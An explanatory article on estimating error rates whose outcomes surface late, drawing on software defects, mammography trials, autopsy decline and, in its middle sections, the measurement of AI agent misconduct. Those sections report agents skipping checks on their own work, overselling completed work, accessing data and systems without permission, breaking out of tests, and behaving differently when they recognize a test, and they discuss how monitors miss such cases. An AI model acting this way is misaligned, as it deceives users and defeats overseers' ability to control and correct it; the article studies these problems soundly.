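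The company could eventually detect this mistake because the corrected rate would rise over time. For a version that errs in 10% of cases, it would go from 5.4% after three months to 6.7% after a year and 8.0% after two. With the right discovery speed, the corrected rate would stay about the same.

Software researchers have the same problem with dormant defects, which are faults that go unnoticed for several releases. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) gives the example of a fault introduced in a project's first release and fixed only in the third. Anyone who labeled the code before the fix would have recorded it as free of faults. Later discoveries can only turn "clean" labels into "faulty" ones, so the bias always makes recent code look better than it is.

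Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi (2020) found in *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* that these wrong labels make tools for predicting faulty code catch fewer faults, and probably keep researchers from identifying the best tool. Dropping the latest releases from the data improved accuracy. But a company that wants to judge its newest system can't do this, because it would discard the data it needs.

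### Outcomes that are still open

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include recent cases without counting them as successes. It treats an answer with no known error as "right-censored", meaning that an error could still be found.

Suppose the company has followed 1,000 answers for 12 months and another 1,000 answers from the same system for only six.

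| Period | Answers under observation with no known error | Errors discovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Next six months | 950 | 25 | 2.6% |

The newer answers drop out of the calculation after six months because the company has no further information about them. The share of answers that would get through a full year without a known error is 95% × 97.4%, or 92.5%, so users would discover errors in 7.5%. This calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier method, gives a higher rate than dividing the 125 known errors by 2,000 answers, which gives 6.3%. It assumes that errors in the newer answers will surface as quickly as those in the older ones did, and it doesn't estimate what happens after the first year.

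Adjusting for age can change a comparison substantially. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of the lines from AI agents were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the lines from people. But the AI lines were younger on average. In a survival analysis that compared code within the same project and adjusted for file type, AI lines were 11% more likely to be changed at any given age. That difference could be due to chance (the ratio's 95% confidence interval was 0.85 to 1.45).

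The result can also depend on how long a study follows the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe studies with follow-ups from three days to about a year. In their own earlier data, AI and human code fared about equally in the first 14 days, but over at least five months developers changed the AI code at a 17% lower rate.

Large datasets can also contain less information than they seem to. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line of code as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed code from the AI agent Devin sooner than human code. But one edit often changes many lines in the same project, and when the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed the same result.

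### Late or never

Some errors never surface. If users eventually notice only 80% of a system's mistakes, a system that is wrong 10% of the time will level off at an apparent error rate of 8%. A system that is wrong 8% of the time, and whose mistakes all surface, would produce the same curve. Waiting longer won't help tell the two apart, but checking a random sample of the unquestioned answers can.

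If a developer deletes a faulty line of code while adding a feature, nobody will ever report the fault. Statisticians call the deletion a competing event. Treating the line as censored would imply that its fault might still surface later, so Xia and Miller used a method that counts each kind of change separately. They estimated that bug fixes changed 4.0% of AI-written lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written ones.

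That is some evidence that AI code contained more faults, although developers might also have looked at it more closely. The result also depends on which changes are counted as bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result changed with how they classified the changes.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Some cancers that breast screening misses come to light later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test whether AI could safely take over some of the reading of mammograms.

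*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the risk in each mammogram and used the score to assign it to one or two radiologists. According to Lund University, it also marked suspicious areas for them. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies.

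| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first women joined the trial in April 2021 and the last in December 2022. The researchers then had to wait up to two years for interval cancers to appear, and they published the results in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. They had interim results much sooner, because counting the cancers found at screening doesn't require a long follow-up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

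The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, defined in advance as less than 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support met that standard. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says AI "achieved a 12% reduction", but the trial doesn't establish any reduction. The groups differed by about 11 interval cancers. A trial would need roughly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

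The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. If so, about 1.2 per 1,000 women in the standard group had a cancer that was still undetected at the end of follow-up. Counting those as misses would lower the sensitivity of standard reading from 73.8% to at most 63%.

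Some of those cancers will surface at a later screening. Others may never cause symptoms, and finding those doesn't help the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a statement by an expert panel, says that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. But slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm could also be small and contained. The next round of screening would be a better test, because if AI mainly found cancers earlier, that round should find fewer in the group screened with AI.

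An interval cancer isn't always a reading error, either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists re-examine the screening images of 46 interval cancers in Norway, knowing where each cancer had appeared. The radiologists judged that 8 had been obvious, 10 had shown subtle signs, 9 had shown only nonspecific signs, and 19 had shown nothing that warranted calling the woman back. Doctors had diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after the screening. Waiting longer therefore reveals more misses but also adds more cancers that weren't visible at the time. In a randomized trial, these invisible cancers should be equally common in both groups, so they make a difference harder to detect without favoring either group.

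How soon doctors discover a miss also depends on how hard they look. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear mammogram, a median of 239 days later. Half of them were found because high-risk patients were getting additional MRI scans. A hospital without those scans would probably have found these cancers later and, for a while, would have seemed to miss fewer.

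### What a revert rate can show

Software companies get a faster signal from reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly.

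This suggests that AI didn't cause a sudden wave of obvious failures. It is weaker evidence about less obvious faults, partly because developers may take longer to revert them. The study measured the share of each month's changes that *were reverts*, not the share that *were later reverted*. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in one quarter and 1,500 in the next, and developers revert every faulty change one quarter after it was made. If 2% of changes are faulty, the second quarter has 20 reverts among 1,500 changes, or 1.3%, and quality seems to have improved. If 3% of the first quarter's changes were faulty, the revert share would be 2%, the same as at a company with steady output and 2% faulty changes. The problem is worse when output grows quickly, and the total number of changes at the company in the study roughly tripled.

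A revert also requires someone to notice the fault.

Share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone notices the fault and reverts the change

If the share of changes that were faulty rose from 2% to 3% while the chance of a faulty change being reverted fell from 60% to 40%, the share of all changes reverted for faults would stay at 1.2%. That chance may well have fallen at this company, where the share of changes that a person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%.

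Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4, total changes by 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days, but those periods are too short to catch faults that take months to surface. AI's share of changes came close to 90% only at the end of the study, so much of its code was still new.

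Studies of open-source projects show that reverts can lead to different conclusions from other signals. Xia and Miller found significantly more bug fixes in AI code, but their estimate for reverts ranged from 43% fewer to three and a half times as many. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that developers reverted Devin's changes more often but did not revise any agent's code more than human code.

A company could make its revert rate more informative by tracing each revert to the change it undid, then comparing changes of the same age. It would still need to check a random sample of the changes that weren't reverted to estimate how often developers notice faults.

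### Early substitutes for the final outcome

One way to avoid waiting is to run a new system on old cases whose outcomes are already known. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, an AI that scores mammograms for cancer risk from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian screenings from 2009 to 2018.

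| Share given the highest risk score | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| All screenings | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The newer version was better at recognizing cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better with those they had missed or that weren't yet visible. A combined measure of how well each version ranked cancers above other cases rose from 0.908 to 0.928, mainly because most of the cancers in the data had been found at screening. Someone who saw only that measure might have expected the newer version to prevent more interval cancers.

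A high score on an old mammogram doesn't mean the AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis. In the Norwegian review of 46 interval cancers, Transpara gave 17 the highest score but marked the right place in only 11 of them. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 25% of future interval cancers but located the exact lesion in only 58% of those. Replaying old cases also can't show whether a radiologist would have acted on the AI's warning. Another risk with language models is that the outcomes of old cases may have been in the training data.

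Another substitute is to count the errors that surface early. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI-written changes are faulty, and 30 of those faults surface within two weeks. A new version of the AI tests its own code and avoids 20 of the 30 quick faults, but none of the 70 slow ones. The early count falls by two-thirds, while total faults fall by only a fifth. Dividing the 10 early faults by the old 30% would give an estimate of 33 faults, when there are 80. Developers can easily cause this underestimate by using the early count to decide what to fix.

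A company can also learn the truth sooner by using a better check. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women who had clear mammograms but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Among those who got an additional MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. But because the trial included only high-risk women, it can't show how many cancers the mammograms missed overall, just as a review of only flagged answers can't show how many errors an AI made overall.

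To compare systems by an early measure, the company needs evidence that past improvements in the measure led to improvements in the final outcome, preferably across several changes of system. It isn't enough that the measure predicts the outcome in individual cases. Transpara's highest score does that, since both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers but only 10% or 11% of all screenings. Even if past improvements in the measure did lead to better outcomes, a new system can be an exception, so the company has to keep following a random sample of its outputs until the final outcome is known.

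## What has been measured about AI agents' misconduct in real use

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, sometimes take unauthorized actions or misreport what they did. Developers call this misalignment when the behavior departs from what people intended. Estimates of its frequency in real use range from about one in 50 coding sessions to one in tens of thousands. The estimates come from different sessions and use different definitions, so neither can simply replace the other.

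### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reads the sessions of its own employees' coding agents. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that could read both the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Over tens of millions of sessions, it had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. OpenAI sends the more serious alerts to people for review.

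The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but people looked mainly at what it flagged, and a flag isn't proof of misconduct. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a similar service for customers, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review. It also warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

If there were 30 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in one of every 30,000, so its false-alarm rate would be very low even if every alert was false. The main uncertainty is how many cases the monitor missed or graded too leniently. The table assumes that all 1,000 alerts were real.

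| Monitor's sensitivity | Real cases | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,250 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 300 |

OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. To show that the monitor catches at least half of all cases, reviewers would have to establish that the unflagged sessions contain no more than 1,000 missed cases. By the rule of three, they would need to read about 90,000 random unflagged sessions and find no cases.

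The absence of top-level alerts also depends on the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each top-level case, there were probably no more than four; if it had a 10% chance, there could have been as many as 28. Both limits assume that the monitor catches or misses each case independently. If it can't detect a certain kind of misconduct, any number of such cases could have occurred. OpenAI also runs other monitors, including older models, over the same sessions, which helps if they don't make the same mistakes as the main monitor.

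### Comparing the monitor with employees' reports

OpenAI offered one piece of evidence about cases the monitor might have missed. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, and others they hadn't reported.

Ecologists use a similar comparison, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area when they can't catch them all. Suppose employees report 30 cases of misconduct, and the monitor flags 120 real cases, including 24 of those 30. The monitor caught 80% of the reported cases. If it also caught 80% of the unreported ones, its 120 cases are 80% of the total, which would be 150.

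Estimated total = cases on the first list × cases on the second list ÷ cases on both lists

The estimate here is 120 × 30 ÷ 24, or 150 cases. Employees and the monitor together found 126 different cases, which leaves about 24 that neither found.

At OpenAI, every case on the employees' list was also on the monitor's list. The formula therefore gives a total equal to the number of cases the monitor found, which would mean the monitor missed none.

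How much confidence this deserves depends partly on the number of employee reports. With ten reports, a monitor that catches 74% of cases would have a 5% chance of catching all ten. With 100 reports, a monitor would have to catch about 97% of cases to have the same chance of catching them all.

A larger problem is that the cases employees notice may be the easiest for a monitor to catch. In this invented example, most of the 1,000 real cases are subtle.

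| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Monitor catches | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Employees report | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both lists | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The formula gives 280 × 40 ÷ 40, or 280 cases, when there are actually 1,000. The monitor's estimated sensitivity is 100%, but its real sensitivity is 28%. Even if employees reported all 200 obvious cases, the estimate would still be 280.

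An analyst who can tell obvious cases from subtle ones can apply the formula to each group. It gives the right answer, 200, for the obvious cases. For the subtle ones it gives 80 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, because employees never notice these cases and their reports therefore contain no information about them.

The formula can also overstate the total. If employees mostly notice broken software and the monitor mostly flags dishonest reasoning, few cases will appear on both lists, so the formula will produce a high estimate of the cases that both missed.

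Developers can unintentionally make the failures a monitor catches more like the ones people report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reasoning models to find new kinds of failure from how users respond. This is a sensible way to look for unknown problems, but if developers use the results to improve a monitor, the monitor will get better mainly at catching what people notice. Comparing it with people's reports will then make it look better than it is.

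A random sample of sessions makes a better second list, because a session's chance of being on it doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed a problem.

### Severe misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions

In another 2026 study, researchers used a language model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from their own use of coding agents. They looked for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakened or skipped a check on its own work without permission, and "overselling", in which an agent told the user that the work was more complete, or better tested, than the transcript showed. The model flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

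The researchers built the judge in several steps.

1. They read individual sessions and chose the two behaviors from what they saw.
2. A language model expanded a short description of each behavior into detailed instructions, with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The researchers then edited these.
3. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, spot-checked cases it called severe, compared its results with a small set of sessions they had labeled by hand, and rewrote the instructions.
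4. A second model made the best case it could that each severe finding was wrong, then decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a working product. If the transcript didn't clearly show either, the judge had to answer no.

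Steps 3 and 4 mainly guard against false alarms, which is a sensible priority for behavior this rare. But rereading severe findings can't reveal the cases the judge missed. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behavior, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

The researchers also had difficulty detecting agents that misled users by leaving something out, because the judge had to search the whole transcript for what was missing. They chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons. If the skeptical second model removed most of the false alarms, the true rates in these sessions are probably higher than the reported ones.

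### One user and the wrong denominator

One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. The researchers report the 1.9% rate of severe evasion for the public sessions in one place and for all 8,600 sessions in another. If it applies to all 8,600, there were about 160 severe cases, and nearly 80 of them came from this user. The rate among everyone else would be about 1%, unless this user also contributed a large share of the sessions. Because the sessions came from a limited number of users, they contain less information than 8,600 unrelated sessions would.

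The researchers suggest that this user's sessions produced so many cases because they had explicit rules about code review, so the user's agents weren't necessarily worse than other people's. An agent can evade a check only if there is one, and many coding sessions don't require any. If a quarter of the sessions had a check, the rate of severe evasion among those sessions would be 7.6%. A company that introduced review rules could see its overall evasion rate rise even if its agents behaved as before.

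The same problem makes it impossible to rank the models in the study. Suppose two models each evade checks in 5% of the sessions that have checks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a check | 80% | 20% |
| Evasion when there is a check | 5% | 5% |
| Evasion in all sessions | 4% | 1% |

Model A looks four times as bad because people used it on projects with stricter rules. In the real study, each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and the researchers warn against comparing the models. They suggest giving every model the same tasks.

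This study's results are also hard to compare with OpenAI's monitoring, because OpenAI's employees had different projects and rules, and something the study called severe might fall below "moderate" on OpenAI's scale. If 1.9% of 30 million sessions contained a case like these, there would be 570,000 such sessions, compared with OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts. Given those differences, the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor missed more than 99% of cases. Running both judges on the same random sessions would show how much of the gap comes from definitions.

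### Published incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misconduct by its models, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment with cryptocurrency that its testers hadn't given it.

These 19 incidents are good evidence that such things can happen, but we can't calculate a rate from them without the total number of sessions. If OpenAI ran twice as many agents next year and published 38 incidents, the rate per session might not have changed.

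The number of occurrences per incident also varies greatly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report covering 27 occasions when a model in training left itself notes about disregarding its normal constraints. Another of the six reports covers behavior that OpenAI said had occurred "many" times.

One cause can also produce several incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model broke into a real company during a test because a contractor had mistakenly given it internet access. Anthropic said the same contractor's mistake was involved in three cases in which its own models hacked outside companies. Counting these as four independent failures would overstate the number of separate causes.

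Companies also choose which incidents to publish. OpenAI didn't initially disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". If companies are less likely to publish later cases of one kind of misconduct than the first, the published count is a poor measure of how common that kind is. Leaving out repeats still makes sense if the aim is to inform people about new kinds of misconduct.

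After the wiki case, OpenAI introduced a policy for disclosing misconduct, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published in September 2026 with six reports. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal." An increase in reports after September may therefore reflect more disclosure rather than worse behavior.

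*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some deception. The true share of such cases among all incidents could be higher, because successful deception keeps cases out of the catalog. It could also be lower, because people may be more likely to write about deceptive agents than careless ones.

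Delays also distort the count. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June, but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added in mid-October all dated from June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. The small number of known incidents from late summer is therefore weak evidence that the agents had improved, even though OpenAI says it has since tightened its security.

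Several incidents occurred in training or testing, where the figures from March don't apply. OpenAI said in October that it had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation traffic. Before that, monitoring could cover nearly every employee's coding session and still miss other agents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI's staff learned that its models had broken out for a second time only when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed in July that it had been hacked.

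Missing misconduct during training can also affect how the model behaves later. In the hospital data incident, an AI grader didn't consistently flag what the model had done and marked some of its responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted by Forlini, argues that a grader that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. Training could then reduce the kinds of misconduct that graders catch and increase the kinds they miss.

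### When an AI recognizes a test

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing agents in controlled situations. But an AI may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, whereas a tumor doesn't change because a pathologist will look for it. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of misalignment tests.

Making the software around a test more realistic solves only part of the problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, improved its test environment until models could no longer reliably distinguish real tasks run inside it from real use. But when asked, the models could still reliably recognize tests of misconduct from the tasks themselves.

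Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of sessions when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 0.5% when it does. If it recognizes every test, the measured rate of misconduct will be 0.5%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of tests, the measured rate will be about 1.9%, close to the true rate.

### Re-running real requests

Developers can test a new model by giving it old requests, as OpenAI did to estimate how often GPT-5.6 would break its content rules. This comes close to sending the same patient through the same illness again to see whether another doctor would do better, which is impossible in medicine.

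In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether models could tell these re-runs from real use. They ran the test on GPT-5.2 and compared the results with its behavior on traditional tests, which included coding problems, math questions and tests for misconduct.

| Sign that the model recognized a test | Real use | Re-runs | Traditional tests |
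|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, called the session a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned being tested for misconduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in misconduct tests, 0% in others |
| The model's reasoning considered how people were overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows how much a session looks like a test to a separate copy of the model when asked. The copy that did the work may never have considered whether it was being tested. The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

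The re-runs were no more suspicious than real use by all three measures. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations begun by an older model, and it might notice the difference in style.

### How well re-runs predict misconduct

Williams and colleagues also used about 1.3 million conversations to compare forecasts from re-runs with what happened after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from forbidden content to lying about tool use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

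Re-runs were much better than OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether misbehavior would become more or less common. In 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, re-runs predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

Re-runs did less well against the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, they gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but they weren't better on average. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. Those kinds are the most important to predict, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

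The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments. When they removed that mismatch, the worst forecast for any kind of misbehavior was off by a factor of about 2.5.

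The forecast could be accurate even if the rates are wrong, because the same language model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged both the re-runs and the real conversations and could have missed the same misconduct in both. Williams and colleagues also note that detecting deception often depends on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may do less.

### Re-running agents

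Agents are harder to re-run than chatbots because what they do depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm researchers are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past responses from similar tools, and read-only versions of online services.

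To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the additional information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 re-ran its own sessions, its rates of misconduct were also close to those in the real sessions.

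OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure misconduct that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million re-runs.

Even moderately serious misconduct by agents may be too rare for re-runs to show whether a new model is worse. If the monitor raises a moderate alert once in 30,000 sessions, 120,000 re-runs would produce about four. A model with twice the alert rate would average eight, but chance could easily hide that difference. Williams and colleagues suggest re-running more of the requests that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the selection, as in stratified sampling.

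Outside researchers also don't have companies' private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried instead using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by a factor of about three on average. Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misconduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

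The six kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short and don't involve tools, so they give an agent little opportunity to misbehave. Public coding sessions would be a better match, but researchers would also need the files and tools that the agents had at the time.

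## Why checking declines, in hospitals and with AI

To estimate an error rate for a hospital or an AI agent, people have to keep checking cases. US hospitals have mostly stopped performing autopsies, and some of the reasons also apply to AI.

### Two autopsy rates

According to AHRQ, pathologists once autopsied 40% to 50% of non-forensic deaths (those that no coroner or medical examiner investigates), but fewer than 6% by 1994. *Without Autopsies, Hospitals Bury Their Mistakes* (Allen, 2011) reports a similar fall for patients who die in hospitals, from about half around 1960 to about 5%. Teaching hospitals still autopsied around 20% of their dead, while the rate at private and community hospitals could be close to zero.

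The second figure is the autopsy rate for all deaths, including murders, accidents and deaths at home. *The Changing Profile of Autopsied Deaths in the United States, 1972–2007* (Hoyert, 2011) puts it at 19.3% in 1972 and 8.5% in 2007. By 2020 it was 7.4%, according to the College of American Pathologists. COVID-19 may have contributed to the drop after 2007, since pathologists autopsied only 0.9% of the people it killed. The old hospital rate of about 50% can't be compared with the 7.4%, because it covers only deaths in hospitals.

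The overall rate also hides a change in which deaths pathologists examine, as Hoyert's figures show.

| Cause of death | Autopsied in 1972 | Autopsied in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| External causes, such as accidents, suicide and murder | 43.6% | 55.4% |
| Ill-defined | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| All deaths | 19.3% | 8.5% |

Disease caused about 91% of deaths in both years. The autopsy rate for those deaths fell by three-quarters, but the overall rate fell by only 56% because autopsies became more common for deaths from external causes. By 2020, external causes accounted for 60% of autopsies, and only 3% of people who died of disease had one. An autopsy on a murder victim rarely tests a doctor's diagnosis, so the 3% rate is a better measure of how often anyone checks doctors' diagnoses than the overall rate of 7.4%.

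Autopsies are also rarest at the ages when most people die. In 2007, 72% of people who died were 65 or older, but pathologists autopsied fewer than 5% of those who died between 65 and 74, and fewer than 1% of those who died at 85 or older.

Even the national count of autopsies lapsed. The states agreed with the National Center for Health Statistics to leave autopsies out of the data they sent for 1995 to 2002. The latest national rate in AHRQ's 2002 review was from 1994.

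### Why hospitals stopped

Until 1971, the organization that accredits US hospitals, now the Joint Commission, required community hospitals to autopsy 20% of their dead and teaching hospitals 25%. The autopsy rate for all deaths had been stable since the 1950s, but it began to fall at about the time the requirement ended.

The timing suggests that the quota mattered, but the quota can't be the whole explanation. If hospitals were autopsying 40% to 50% of their dead, the average hospital was well above the minimum. Autopsies also declined in countries where the rule never applied. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* (2015), by the European pathologists van den Tweel and Wittekind, describes a fall from about 50% of hospital deaths around 1960 to about 10%. At the university hospital in Kiel, the rate more than halved between 1959 and 1989.

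Paul Schyve, a senior adviser at the Joint Commission, defended dropping the quota, telling Allen that many hospitals had been doing autopsies "simply to meet the numbers" and not to improve care. This is a good reason to doubt that the quota taught doctors much, but a weaker objection if the aim is to measure errors. A hospital that needs one more autopsy to reach 20% may choose a death that didn't puzzle anyone, and too few of these deaths are autopsied when doctors pick the cases they have doubts about. But the quota set only the number of autopsies, so the hospital could also choose whichever family was easiest to ask.

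Hospitals also have a financial reason to do fewer autopsies. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, covers them in its general payments to hospitals instead of paying for each one. John Sinard, who directed Yale's autopsy service, told Allen that a hospital gets this money whether or not it does autopsies, "so the autopsy just becomes an expense." In a survey of hospitals in eight states, an autopsy cost about $1,275. Van den Tweel and Wittekind write that one usually costs more than a few thousand dollars or euros, and that pathologists can earn more in the same time by examining tissue from surgery.

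Doctors also came to trust CT and MRI scans, and some feared that an autopsy would reveal a mistake the family could sue over. Medical schools cut back on pathology teaching, so many doctors start their careers without having attended an autopsy.

Doctors often blame the decline in autopsies on families refusing consent. Van den Tweel and Wittekind describe doctors who thought that 50% to 90% of relatives refuse. But in a German survey, about half of the participants said they would allow an autopsy on a relative, and in another German study, many people who had recently lost a relative in a hospital said nobody had asked them. Van den Tweel and Wittekind write that many doctors seem to have reported a refusal without asking. This casts some doubt on the figures from the Dutch hospital where families appeared to rule out almost four times as many autopsies as doctors did, because doctors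 filled in the questionnaires.

### How fewer checks can raise confidence

If doctors perform fewer autopsies, they discover fewer of their mistakes. This can make them more confident in their diagnoses, and so less likely to request autopsies.

Suppose 20 of a doctor's patients die each year. If the regression on autopsy rates is right, autopsies would reveal about 14 major errors among them in ten years at a hospital that autopsies half of its dead, and about two at a hospital that autopsies 5%. The doctor may be wrong just as often at both hospitals, but will rarely find out at the second.

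As autopsies become rarer, the errors they find also become easier to dismiss. Schyve said the overall error rate was far lower than some studies had found, and called those studies flawed because doctors usually send the most complex cases to autopsy. The regression on autopsy rates supports him, but this bias is large partly because autopsies are rare. The decline in autopsies therefore weakened the evidence that could have persuaded hospitals to do more of them.

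A hospital that performs no autopsies can't learn from them whether its error rate is high or low. In one survey, 63% of hospitals in Louisiana had performed none in a given year.

Hospitals can also lose the ability to check. Van den Tweel and Wittekind warn that autopsies may get worse as pathologists do fewer of them. Hospitals often assign autopsies to their least experienced trainees, and doctors may wait months for a final report, which gives them another reason not to request an autopsy. A Colorado coroner told Allen that some new hospitals have no place to perform autopsies.

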